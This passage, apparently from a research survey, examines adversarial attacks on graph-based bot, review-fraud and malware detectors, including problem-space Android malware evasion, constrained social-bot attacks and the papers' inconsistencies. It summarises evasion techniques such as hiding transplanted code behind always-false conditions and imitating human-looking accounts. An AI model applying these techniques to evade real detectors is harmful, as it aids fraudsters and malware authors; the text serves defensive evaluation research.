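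The 5% is below the 14.5% that random linking would give, but fraudsters may have done nothing to cause this. The number of links among a restaurant's reviews grows roughly with the square of the number of reviews, so popular restaurants supply most of the links. A fake review of a popular restaurant therefore has hundreds of legitimate neighbours whatever its author does. Dou and colleagues attribute the figure partly to the rarity of fraud. The labels come from Yelp's own filter, so the best-disguised fraud is counted as legitimate. A second dataset, from Amazon, labels users as fraudulent if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", which probably catches some honest users who write unhelpful reviews.

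The Yelp graph raises doubts about defences that delete links between dissimilar nodes. Linked reviews had an average feature similarity of 0.83 when they were by the same user and 0.79 when they were of the same product in the same month, even though the share of neighbours with the same label was 90% for the first kind of link and 5% for the second. A fixed similarity threshold, such as the one in Jaccard-GCN, would do little to separate the two.

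Dou and colleagues' model, CARE-GNN, learns from labelled fraud which neighbours to ignore. Trained on 40% of the data, it ranked a random filtered review above a random legitimate one about 76% of the time. An ordinary GCN did so only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, even though nobody had run a generated attack on the graph.

### Changing the object behind the features

A review fraudster controls an account and the text, rating, product and date of a review, and these determine which other reviews it is linked to. Suppose a graph links reviews of the same restaurant if they share a star rating or were posted in the same month. If a restaurant has 200 five-star reviews and has received 12 reviews this month, one more five-star review gains 200 links of the first kind and 12 of the second, so the fraudster cannot add only the link that a gradient-based attack would select.

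Malware researchers have studied the same difficulty in more detail. A malware detector receives a vector of features, such as the permissions an app requests, but the attacker has to change the app itself. Attacks on the vector alone are called feature-space attacks, and attacks on the real object are called problem-space attacks. Berger, Dvir and Hajaj write in *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (2022) that researchers often overlook problem-space attacks, either because they lack knowledge of Android or because they concentrate on general mathematical attacks.

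Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the gap with a formula. Let $z$ be the original app, $\varphi$ the function that extracts its features, and $x=\varphi(z)$ the result. A feature-space attack finds a change $\delta^{*}$ that would make the detector accept the app. The attacker then needs a real transformation $T$ of the app, and generally gets

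$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^{*} + \eta .$$

The extra term $\eta$ contains side-effect features, which change only because the modified app has to work. Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a score of 3 and accepts anything below 0. Adding two harmless-looking features with weights of −2 each would bring the score to −1. But if the code for each feature also needs a component with a weight of +0.6, the real score is 3 − 4 + 1.2 = 0.2, and the detector still flags the app.

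According to Pierazzi and colleagues, a realistic attack must meet four kinds of constraint. It may use only transformations that the attacker can carry out. It must preserve the object's function, which for malware is the malicious behaviour. The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the attack must survive ordinary processing, such as the removal of unused code.

They then built an attack on Android malware that meets all four. It takes working pieces of code from harmless apps and measures the features each piece adds, including side effects. It discards any piece whose overall effect makes an app look more malicious, and adds the most useful of the rest until the detector classifies the app as harmless. The new code sits behind a condition that is always false but hard for an analysis tool to recognise as false, so the code never runs and the malware works as before.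 A piece may add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The attack targeted DREBIN, a linear detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Against both detectors, the attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app it could process, taking a few minutes per app on average. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool failed, and the attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector. Still, the result shows that restricting an attack to feasible actions does not always make it weak.

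Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. A model that withstands every feature change the real constraints allow is therefore safe against the real attack too. A failure in feature space does not prove that a real attack exists, because there may be no real object with the required features.

Setting a realistic budget is also difficult. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on the number of changed features matters less in the problem space, since one piece of transplanted code can alter many features. The single five-star review above likewise creates over 200 links. A generated attack with a budget of five links therefore has more freedom than a real fraudster, since it can choose any five, but makes fewer changes than a real fraudster easily could.

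### What the attacker sees

Review sites publish most of their graph but keep their detector secret. *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (2017), a study of review fraud on the Chinese site Dianping, used public reviews and the shops they belong to. Dianping filters reviews with an algorithm that it does not disclose. A fraudster could presumably collect the same public data, and may learn some of the labels by noting which reviews the site filters.

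Social networks can hide more from attackers. Renren's detector uses refused friend requests, which only Renren can see for all its users. The operator of a fake account knows how that account's requests fared, but cannot easily compare them with those of normal accounts.

Network intrusion detectors are even harder to observe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot access such a detector's gradients and that operators do not design it to answer outsiders' queries. The features of network traffic also depend on each other, so an attacker cannot set them one by one. This conclusion favours the paper's own proposal, a lightweight alternative to the usual defences, but the description of the attacker's position seems fair.

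Researchers can also infer what attackers know from their attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence that an attacker had used gradients in a real incident. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords and payment details. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, so the company's experts had to review them by hand.

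Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small subset of the others and found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. However, the sample would have missed any page that somebody had optimised well past the decision boundary, because such a page would have received a confident "harmless" score. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

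Papers that simulate attacks make quite different assumptions about what the attacker can see. *ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that someone running social bots cannot access the whole network, while *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) assumes that a fraud gang has the original graph and some of the labels. The second assumption suits public reviews better than medical insurance claims, which the same paper also studies.

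### What each action costs

Benchmarks usually count every link as one change. On Renren, people accepted only 26% of the friend requests that fake accounts sent, compared with 79% of those from normal accounts. If every stranger accepts independently with probability 0.26, an operator who wants any five friends needs about 19 requests on average. An operator who needs five particular strangers to accept succeeds with probability $0.26^5$, or about 0.12%. An optimised attack that depends on exact links is therefore much harder to carry out than one that can use whatever links it gets.

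Real operators of fake accounts choose targets who are likely to accept a friend request. Their tools, one of which cost $37, search for popular users, who tend to be less careful about strangers. The operators also tailor the fake profiles. In the hand-checked sample, 77% of the fake accounts posed as women, while women made up 46.5% of Renren's users.

A limit of 40 friend requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the fake accounts without flagging any normal ones. An attacker can stay under such a limit by sending requests more slowly. Accounts in the largest group had an average of 155 normal friends each, which would take about 600 requests at an acceptance rate of 26%, or 30 hours at 20 requests an hour. Refusals are harder to avoid, and they leave evidence because the detector treats a low acceptance rate as a sign of a fake account. Generated attacks lack this evidence because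 they include no failed attempts to create a link.

An attacker's effort outside the graph, such as time, is easy to overlook. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first, so ranking the two by time instead of queries would have reversed their order. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

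Researchers rarely measure the money and labour that attacks require. Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 of the 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 as research on attacking or defending machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who argues that optimising an evasive example takes far fewer resources than building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature.

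### What feedback arrives, and when

Query-based attacks need an answer to each query. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, gives attackers little feedback. It has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. The outcome depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so an attacker may not know which action caused it or whether a model was involved.

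The clearest feedback an attacker gets about a social bot is its suspension, which also means losing the account. An attack that needs 320 attempts is easy to carry out if each attempt is one web request, but impractical if each failure loses an account that took weeks to build. Yang, Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that existing black-box attacks on graphs require many queries, which could themselves lead a platform to suspend the bots. The limited queries that GRB allows suit a contest with an open scoring system better than a platform that suspends bots.

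Feedback also goes out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern detectors change over time. What an attacker learned from last month's rejections may not apply after the operator retrains the model. Retraining on recent, unchecked data could also help the attacker by giving them a chance to poison it.

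### What remains to be done after evasion

Most phishing attempts fail. An attacker whose page evades the detector gains nothing until they deceive a visitor into handing over a password, and the page becomes useless as soon as somebody adds it to a blocklist, as Apruzzese (2022) notes in a talk.

These later aims limit how an attacker can hide. A fake account on Renren could avoid suspicion by sending no friend requests, but then it would have nobody to advertise to. Somebody paid to post a five-star review of a particular restaurant cannot change the restaurant or the rating, and so cannot change the review's links to other reviews of the same product with the same rating. They can choose only the wording, the date, the account and any other reviews that account posts as cover. In a benchmark, changing the review to two stars would count as a successful attack if it made the review look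 legitimate, even though the client paid for five.

The attacker's goal also determines which errors matter. Fraudsters want the model to classify fraud as legitimate, and seldom gain when it flags an honest customer, unless they are trying to harm a competitor. A misclassification rate over all nodes counts both errors equally. Global attacks such as Metattack suit a saboteur, but it is hard to see what a spammer or a thief would gain from lowering accuracy across the whole graph.

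### How much knowledge to assume

The usual argument against testing only against attackers who resemble today's is that attackers learn, so defenders should assume that they know more than they have shown. Pierazzi and colleagues give their attacker perfect knowledge for this reason, and cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Dou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fraudsters probe the graphs that defenders use and change their behaviour to look less suspicious. Renren's thresholds would probably soon stop working if their exact values leaked, since an operator could send requests more slowly.

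An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best and repeats. This is the same search as in a gradient-based attack, except that the candidate changes are random. But the attacker needs feedback, which a system like Facebook's withholds.

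Apruzzese and colleagues reply that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common. Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less if we separate what an attacker knows from what the attacker can do. An attacker can learn about a detector from a leak, a former employee or a long series of experiments. But somebody who knows every weight in Renren's detector still cannot make a stranger accept a friend request. A sensible evaluation would therefore assume a well-informed attacker, allow only actions that a real attacker could take, and report results for a less informed attacker separately.

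The limits on attackers' actions can also change, but more slowly. The Renren figures are from 2011, and the 26% acceptance rate may not hold for fake accounts that use language models to write convincing profiles and messages. The rule that the other person must accept a request is likely to last longer than any particular rate.

The table lists what attackers can do, know and want in four settings. The payments column is based on how payment systems generally work, not on field studies of fraudsters, so it most needs checking with someone who runs one.

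| | Social bots | Review fraud | Financial transactions | Malware or intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feasible actions** | Create accounts, edit their profiles and posts, request links, drop their own links | Open accounts, choose the wording and date, post other reviews as cover | Open or buy accounts, choose the amount, time and recipient of their own payments, use accomplices | Add code that leaves the program working, alter the timing or size of their own traffic |
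| **Infeasible actions** | Make a stranger accept a link, change links between other people | Add or remove single links, edit other people's reviews, change the product or rating the client paid for | Erase completed payments, create payments between strangers | Set each feature independently, remove the code or traffic that the attack needs |
| **Knowledge** | Public profiles and the fate of their own requests, but not the detector or other users' refused requests | Public reviews and perhaps which ones the site filters, but not how the filter works | Their own payments and which of them went through, but not the bank's full graph or labels | Sometimes a published detector design for malware, but little about a private network's detector |
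| **Goal** | Reach many real users before suspension | Keep the paid review visible and shift the product's rating | Move the money out before the bank freezes the account | Carry out the malicious function on the victim's device or network |

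## Limiting a simulated attack to the actions a real attacker has

Most generated attacks limit only the number of changes, so the search may pick any change that helps, including a link between two strangers. To simulate a real attacker, a researcher has to add domain constraints that restrict the search to changes the attacker could actually make. These constraints can cut an attack's success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero, but such a drop does not prove that real attackers are harmless.

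### Limits on which nodes the attacker can reach

The first constraints concerned nodes. Zügner and colleagues had already confined Nettack's changes to a set of attacker nodes, but the attacker could still hold the best-connected nodes in the graph. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, added a limit on how prominent the nodes could be. Their attacker chooses a set $S$ of nodes to alter, subject to

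$$|S| \le r, \qquad d_i \le m \ \text{ for every } i \in S,$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. The cap on degree stands in for fame. Somebody may run a few bots or hijack an ordinary account, but is unlikely to control a celebrity's. A follow-up, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), keeps both limits and gives the example of an attacker who hacks a handful of users so that a recommender system shows certain political content to many others.

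In the 2020 experiments, the attacker could alter 1% of the nodes in a citation graph, and added the same small vector to the features of each. The looser degree cap excluded roughly the top 10% of nodes by degree, and the tighter one the top 30%. The attacker knew the graph but not the model, so Ma and colleagues looked for a way to choose nodes from the graph alone. They proved, under simplifying assumptions about a GCN with $L$ layers, that the expected effect of altering node $i$ on the total loss is proportional to

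$$I_i = \sum_{j} \big[M^{L}\big]_{ji},$$

where $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a random walk of $L$ steps from node $j$ ends at $i$. A node scores highly if many short walks end there.

Choosing the highest-scoring nodes raised the loss as predicted but soon stopped lowering accuracy, because the chosen nodes tended to affect the same targets, which the attack had already flipped. Ma and colleagues therefore corrected the method so that, after each choice, it skips the chosen node's neighbours and ignores the targets that the choice has probably flipped.

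The corrected attack's effect on Cora depended on the model. Under the looser cap, it lowered the accuracy of a two-layer GCN from 85.6% to 78.5%, and that of JK-Net, a seven-layer network that combines the outputs of all its layers, from 86.2% to 52.7%. The tighter cap, which denies the attacker more of the well-connected nodes, left accuracy about two points higher for the GCN (80.7%) and six points higher for JK-Net (59.1%). The uncorrected attack, which optimises the wrong quantity, did less damage to JK-Net under the looser cap than altering random nodes did, leaving accuracy at 71.2% rather than 68.8%.

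The attacker in these experiments had some knowledge of the model. Ma and colleagues decided which features to change, and in which direction, by using the victim model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, as a substitute for an attacker's knowledge of the subject. The constraints also specify where the attacker may act but not which changes are possible there.

### The feasible set for a social bot

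Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *BOCLOAK*, restrict the actions as well as the nodes. Their attacker runs a social bot on a network where accounts follow each other, and wants a graph-based detector to classify the bot as human. The attack takes place after training, and the attacker either edits an existing bot or creates a new one. If $v_t$ is the bot and $\Delta E$ the set of changes to follow links, the permitted changes form the feasible set

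$$\mathcal{F}(B) = \big\{\Delta E : |\Delta E| \le B,\ \ \Delta E \text{ incident to } v_t,\ \ \Psi(\Delta E) \le 0 \big\}.$$

The first condition is the usual budget. The second requires every changed link to begin or end at the bot. The function $\Psi$ covers plausibility, including the direction and timing of links. A bot can follow anyone, but its operator cannot make a person follow it back. A new bot with few links should also not suddenly attract many well-connected, long-standing accounts. An attack under these rules maximises the detector's loss over $\mathcal{F}(B)$, whereas an ordinary attack maximises it over every graph within the budget.

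In TwiBot-22, a dataset of one million Twitter accounts, a bot could follow or be followed by every other account, which makes about two million possible links. Humans hold 860,057 of the accounts, so if the attacker can't force humans to follow the bot back, about 43% of the possible links are removed. More than 1.1 million remain before any check on timing is applied.

Mukherjee and colleagues also limit how often the attack imitates the same account, normally to three times. If the platform catches one copy, it can look for the others by their shared pattern.

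### Comparing neighbourhoods by optimal transport

BOCLOAK computes no gradients of the detector. It tries to make the bot's neighbourhood resemble that of another account, for which it needs a measure of how different two neighbourhoods are. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving earth cheaply, provides one. Each neighbour is a heap of earth whose position depends on that neighbour's features. The distance between two neighbourhoods is the least work needed to turn one set of heaps into the other:

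$$D = \min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i,\ \ \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j .$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the sizes of the heaps on each side, $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit from heap $i$ to heap $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount moved.

Suppose account age is the only feature, and moving weight between two ages is measured by the difference in years. One account has two equally weighted neighbours, aged one and seven years, and another has neighbours aged two and eight. The best plan moves each half of the weight by one year, so the distance is 1. Matching one with eight and seven with two would give 6. Optimal transport can also detect differences between sets of neighbours with the same average age. A third account has two neighbours aged four, the same average as the first account's, but the distance between the two is 3 because each half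 of the weight has to move three years.

In BOCLOAK the features also include whether the neighbour is a bot, how many links it has, who follows whom, and its profile and content. A small neural network learns the costs from labelled accounts, so that neighbourhoods of the same class are close together and those of different classes are far apart. An extra term spreads the plan over more pairs of neighbours, which makes it more stable. For each bot, Mukherjee and colleagues then subtract its distance to the nearest other bot from its distance to the nearest human. A small or negative result means that the bot's surroundings look human. The attack uses such bots as templates if the detector already misclassifies them as human, and makes the target resemble one of them.

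### What one link did

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the attack on BotRGCN, a GNN that processes different types of link separately. They picked 50 bots that the model classified correctly and attacked them one at a time, restoring the graph after each attack. The table gives misclassification rates in percent at a budget of one link. In the columns without domain constraints, an attack could freely rewire the target's own links, so it could give the target human followers. Cresci-15 is a Twitter dataset of 5,301 accounts, and BotSim-24 contains 2,907 accounts, with bots driven by language models.

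| Dataset | Attack | No domain constraints | No domain constraints, with GNNGuard | Domain constraints | Domain constraints, with GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | Random change | – | – | 8.67 | 7.33 |
| Cresci-15 | Nettack | 94.67 | 90.10 | 4.32 | 3.78 |
| Cresci-15 | BOCLOAK | 99.34 | 98.91 | 99.34 | 98.91 |
| TwiBot-22 | Random change | – | – | 5.12 | 2.00 |
| TwiBot-22 | Nettack | 79.77 | 41.72 | 9.33 | 8.67 |
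| TwiBot-22 | BOCLOAK | 86.67 | 84.67 | 86.67 | 84.67 |
| BotSim-24 | Random change | – | – | 3.03 | 0.67 |
| BotSim-24 | Nettack | 56.57 | 51.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BotSim-24 | BOCLOAK | 58.22 | 52.68 | 58.22 | 52.68 |

On Cresci-15, the constraints reduced Nettack's success rate from 94.67% to 4.32%. The success rates of FGA, PR-BCD and GOttack, a newer attack, also fell from at least 96% to about 4%. Four of the five people who wrote the BOCLOAK paper had earlier written GOttack. BOCLOAK's figures are the same with and without the constraints, presumably because it already follows them.

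Nettack worked badly under the constraints, with or without GNNGuard. Its misclassification rate was 3.78% with the defence and 4.32% without it, a difference of about a quarter of one bot among 50 targets. BOCLOAK fooled the same defended detector 98.91% of the time. Somebody who tested GNNGuard only with the constrained Nettack might therefore wrongly credit the defence for the low rate.

On TwiBot-22, how effective GNNGuard appears depends on the attack used to test it. It nearly halved the success of the unconstrained Nettack. It made no clear difference to the constrained Nettack, which had little success even without the defence, and it lowered BOCLOAK's success by only two points. A researcher who tested GNNGuard against just one of these attacks could therefore conclude that it works well, that it is unnecessary or that it is ineffective.

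BOCLOAK's success rate was lower on BotSim-24, at 58.22%. Bots in that dataset have about 19 links on average, compared with 3.6 in TwiBot-22, so a single new link changes the neighbourhood less. The unconstrained attacks did no better there. The detector also mattered, since BOCLOAK fooled GAT on the same dataset 88.74% of the time. Against BotRGCN with a budget of five links, its success rate rose to 99.33%, and defences began to help. RobustGCN reduced the rate to 66.20% and GNNGuard to 79.21%. The constrained Nettack scored 0% with and without these defences, so a test using only that attack would not have shown their effect.

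The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper reports some results inconsistently. For the two defences at five links, a second table gives 44.00% and 89.21%, although BOCLOAK's other results are almost identical in the two tables. The rate for the constrained FGA is 54.98% in the main text and 0.00% in the appendix. The large contrasts do not depend on any one of these figures, but a ranking of defences that differ by a few points would.

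### Filtering an old attack and searching again

A researcher can restrict an attack's search to permitted changes, or run the original search and discard any changes that break the rules. The second method is easier but makes the attack look weaker than it is.

Suppose a detector gives a bot a score of 1.5 and flags any account that scores above 0. The score would drop by 3 if a certain person followed the bot, and by 2 if the bot followed a certain account. If the attack can add only one link, an unrestricted search picks the person's follow. If the researcher then removes that link because nobody can force the person to follow a bot, the score stays at 1.5 and the attack fails. A search limited to permitted links would pick the bot's own follow, lower the score to −0.5 and succeed.

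Mukherjee and colleagues do not say which method they used for the older attacks, but several details suggest filtering. They ran the attacks' original code and say they modified only the data loading. They also set PR-BCD to treat the graph as undirected, which may mean that any link to a human included the forbidden follow-back. On Cresci-15, a random change worked 8.67% of the time, about twice as often as any of the four optimised attacks under the constraints. An attack that had searched more than a thousand permitted links for the best one should beat a random choice, unless its surrogate model was badly misleading.

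None of this is conclusive, because the gap between 4.32% and 8.67% is only about two bots out of 50, and the random result varied by five points between runs. At five links the order reversed, with 22.35% for Nettack and 12.00% for random changes. Filtering could also explain the reversal, since a longer list of proposed changes is more likely to contain some that are allowed.

Which links were forbidden may explain part of the fall, even if the test was fair to the older attacks. Among the TwiBot-22 bots with at least one human follower, BotRGCN missed 4,590 and caught 1,885. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a single human follower can mislead a detector, but their counts show only a correlation, since a bot convincing enough to fool the detector probably also attracts more followers. If human followers do make a bot look human, though, the constraints removed the most useful links,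 and even a perfect search would have been less effective.

The 4.32% figure is therefore little evidence of how well BotRGCN would withstand a constrained attacker who uses gradients. Testing that would require rerunning Nettack and PR-BCD with the search itself confined to $\mathcal{F}(B)$. A paper that reports a low misclassification rate under constraints should at least give the rates for the undefended model and for random permitted changes. If the undefended model has about the same rate, the result is no evidence for the defence. If random changes cause as many misclassifications as optimised ones, the attack probably needs fixing.

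### How strictly BOCLOAK follows its own rules

BOCLOAK's success rates also need checking against the threat model. The definition of $\mathcal{F}(B)$ limits the total number of links added or removed, but the published procedure counts only additions. In the paper's worked example, the attack removes the target bot's five links and adds four new ones, for a total of nine changes. A real operator can easily unfollow accounts, so leaving deletions uncounted is not unrealistic in itself. However, it means that "one link" understates the number of changes, and it makes comparisons with attacks that count deletions unfair.

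The attack also copies most of the template's profile onto the target. An operator can rewrite a username and a description, but the link budget does not count these changes, and FGA was not allowed to change features at all. The extra freedom could matter a great deal on Cresci-15, where bots have an average of 0.22 links, so at least 78% of them have none. The detector must classify those bots mostly from their profiles, and BOCLOAK replaces the profile with one from a bot that already passes as human. Copying the profile without changing the links would show how much the link contributes, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not report that test.

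In another test, they switched off the part of the training that places missed bots close to humans, and success on Cresci-15 at five links fell from 99.67% to 38.21%. This version presumably still copied profiles, which suggests that copying a profile was not enough without a good choice of template.

The published procedure enforces timing less strictly than the formula implies. $\Psi$ appears as a hard condition, but the procedure checks only for human follow-backs and the number of added links. Timing enters as a penalty during training, when the method learns its distance measure, and the penalty weights differences in account age a quarter as much as differences in degree. The procedure also adjusts the target's time-related features, such as its age. Nobody can change the date an existing account was opened, though someone creating a new bot has some choice over when to create it.

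The method also relies heavily on follows from other bots, which the rules allow, although they forbid new follows from humans. On TwiBot-22, templates with bot followers received 95.8% of the weight when the attack chose which accounts to imitate. A real operator would have to own or hire the follower accounts, keep them active and accept that the platform might link them to each other. Yet each such follow counts as only one change in the attack's budget.

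In another respect the constraints are too strict. Operators can follow many people and wait for some to follow back. If each person did so independently at Renren's 26% acceptance rate, a bot that followed ten people would have a 95% chance of at least one follow-back. Renren was a different network with a different kind of link, so this calculation is only an illustration. A more faithful simulation would let the attacker choose whom to approach, then randomly determine who responds. It could also penalize the attacker for refusals.

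### What "no queries" means

Mukherjee and colleagues describe their setting as black-box. The attacker knows the training graph, all its labels and the types of feature in use, but doesn't know the detector's design, weights or scores, and cannot query it. Yet the attack needs templates that the detector misclassifies, and in the experiments these came from comparing the true labels with the detector's predictions.

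The proposed explanation is that a real attacker can see which accounts the platform removes and which remain active, so a known bot that survives has presumably escaped detection. This is reasonable for an operator who watches a few hundred of their own bots, but watching accounts gives much poorer information than the experiments used. A surviving account may have fooled the detector, or the platform may not have examined it yet. The platform may have suspended an account because a user reported it rather than because the detector flagged it. An operator also seldom knows for certain which of other people's accounts are bots.

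The simulated attacker, by contrast, immediately gets a correct answer for every bot in the graph, and TwiBot-22 has 139,943 bots. This amounts to one query per bot on the unaltered graph, which gives far less information than testing each new change against the detector. To measure how much the attack depends on these answers, a researcher could hide most of them, flip some at random and see how quickly the attack becomes less effective.

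The number of templates also depends on how good the detector is. On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN had an F1 score of only 0.58, so many bots there need no attack to evade it. F1 combines the share of bots that a detector finds with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and a perfect score is 1. On Cresci-15, BotRGCN's F1 was 0.98, so templates must have been much scarcer, but the attack succeeded even more often. Limiting the attack to three copies per template lowered its success rate there only from 100% to 99.34%.

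### New bots and what they are for

The results above are for existing bots, but Mukherjee and colleagues also added new ones. With a single link per new bot, BOCLOAK fooled BotRGCN about 98% of the time on both Cresci-15 and TwiBot-22. Random links worked nearly as well in larger numbers. On TwiBot-22, a new bot with one random link passed as human 13.33% of the time, and one with 20 random links 96.67% of the time. An operator who can follow 20 accounts would hardly need an optimised attack against this detector.

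BotSim-24 was again harder to attack. A new bot with one link chosen by BOCLOAK passed 14.50% of the time, compared with 10.00% for a random link. With 20 links, BOCLOAK's rate rose only to 67.49%. A benchmark with only the two Twitter datasets would have made it seem that injection nearly always works.

All of these attacks remain simulations. Mukherjee and colleagues altered a stored graph and tested it on a detector they had trained themselves, so no platform could have noticed the deletions, the sudden change of profile or the new followers. $\mathcal{F}(B)$ also has no condition on what the bot must still accomplish. Mukherjee and colleagues prefer bots to humans as templates because a bot's links are more likely to suit a bot's purposes, such as promotion. But they did not measure how many people a disguised bot could still reach, and an attack that begins by cutting the target's existing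 links may well reduce that number.

### Gangs of fraudsters and groups of bots

A single bot is the simplest case. Choi and colleagues simulate fraud gangs with an attack called MonTi. It adds new nodes $\mathcal{V}_{\text{in}}$ and links $\mathcal{E}_{\text{in}}$ to make the gang's existing fraud nodes look legitimate, subject to

$$|\mathcal{V}_{\text{in}}| \le \Delta, \qquad |\mathcal{E}_{\text{in}}| \le \eta,$$

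and every new link must touch at least one new node. The scenarios are fake reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Earlier injection attacks grouped their targets at random, while MonTi's targets are fraud nodes that metadata or relations in the graph connect. It creates all the new nodes together and divides the link budget among them as needed, so one account can have many links and another few. A gang could plausibly organise itself like this.

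The attacked models are also more realistic, and include CARE-GNN and others designed for fraud detection. Choi and colleagues report that MonTi clearly outperformed earlier injection attacks on all five graphs they tested.

But MonTi's limits on actions are about as loose as GRB's. A new node may link to any candidate near the targets, and each continuous feature may take any value between its lowest and highest in the original graph. Choi and colleagues also merge the different types of link into one. MonTi improves on earlier attacks in its choice of targets and victims. Its success shows that fraud detectors are vulnerable to coordinated injection, but not that a gang could create the records the attack requires.

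ROBCTRL, by Yang, Zeng and colleagues, restricts the attacker more directly, allowing changes only to links between the social bots they control and other users, with separate budgets for accounts and links. A separate reinforcement-learning agent controls each of three types of bot: automated bots, which have little personal information and few contacts; "cyborg" bots, which have fuller profiles and seek out contacts; and "evolving" bots, which imitate real users. Each agent adds links and receives a reward of 1 if a surrogate detector misclassifies the target account and −1 otherwise. Yang, Zeng and colleagues report that the attack substantially weakened GNN-based bot detectors.

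The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker knows. Its introduction criticises earlier attacks because bot developers cannot access the entire network, but its formal threat model gives the attacker all posts, profile data and friendships, and some of the labels. The evolving bots are produced by a diffusion model, a type of generator that learns to remove noise from data, which adds noise to a real user's features and then reconstructs them. This yields only a list of numbers similar to a real user's, so somebody would still have to write a profile and posts that match those numbers. Malware researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to turn altered features back into a working app.

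| Attack | What the attacker may change | Main limits | Data | Models attacked | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Features of a few existing nodes | 1% of nodes, none of high degree | Three citation graphs | GCN and two versions of JK-Net | Accuracy down by up to 33.5 points |
| BOCLOAK, Mukherjee and colleagues | One bot's links and profile | Link budget, no forced human followers, plausible timing | Three social-bot datasets | Five bot detectors, with three defences tested on some of them | 58% to 99% of bots pass BotRGCN after one added link |
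| MonTi, Choi and colleagues | New nodes with their features and links | Budgets for nodes and links | Five graphs of reviews, news and insurance claims | Ordinary GNNs and fraud detectors | More effective than earlier injection attacks |
| ROBCTRL, Yang, Zeng and colleagues | New bots' features, and links between controlled bots and other users | Budgets for accounts and links | Social-bot datasets | GNN-based bot detectors | Detectors substantially weakened |

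The results are not comparable across rows because the attacks differ in what they change, how many accounts they use and which models they target. The constraints also don't transfer between settings. BOCLOAK's rule about follow-backs suits a network where links are one-way and voluntary, but it would be meaningless for reviews, where nobody creates links directly. For reviews, a simulated attacker should write whole reviews, and the benchmark should rebuild the links from them before running the detector.

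## Checking that an attack leaves the correct answer unchanged

An adversarial example is supposed to change a model's prediction without changing the correct answer, but an attacker can follow every rule of a threat model and still produce a graph on which the new prediction is right. Suppose an attack removes all of a paper's links to work on neural networks and links it to papers on genetics instead. If a GNN then predicts genetics, the attacker has succeeded, but a careful person with the same evidence might make the same prediction. People can check by eye whether the correct answer has changed in an image, but not in a graph of several thousand nodes, so most benchmarks cap the number of changes and assume that the correct answer stays the same.

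### A random graph whose best classifier is known

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm et al., 2023) tested this assumption on artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model. The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a normal distribution centred on the mean of that class. It links two nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and with a lower probability $q$ if they do not. Because every step is known, a researcher can calculate which class is more likely for a node, given its features, its links and the classes of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier always picks that class, and no other classifier is more accurate on average. Gosch and colleagues therefore count an altered graph as having a new correct answer when the Bayes classifier's answer changes.

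For a new node and two classes A and B, the calculation is short. A link to an A node has probability $p$ if the new node belongs to A and $q$ if it belongs to B, so it multiplies the odds on A by $p/q$. A missing link to an A node multiplies them by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is slightly less than 1. For B nodes both ratios turn upside down. If the two classes are equally large, most of the factors for missing links cancel, which leaves

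$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = F + (n_A-n_B)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

where $F$ is the log-odds from the features, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the node's neighbours in each class.

With $p=0.03$ and $q=0.01$, each link shifts the log-odds by about 1.12 towards the neighbour's class. A node with two A neighbours and feature log-odds of 1.0 for A has total log-odds of 3.24, which makes A about 96% likely. If an attacker adds two links to B nodes, the total falls to 1.00 and A is still the best answer. A third such link lowers the total to −0.12, which makes B the best answer.

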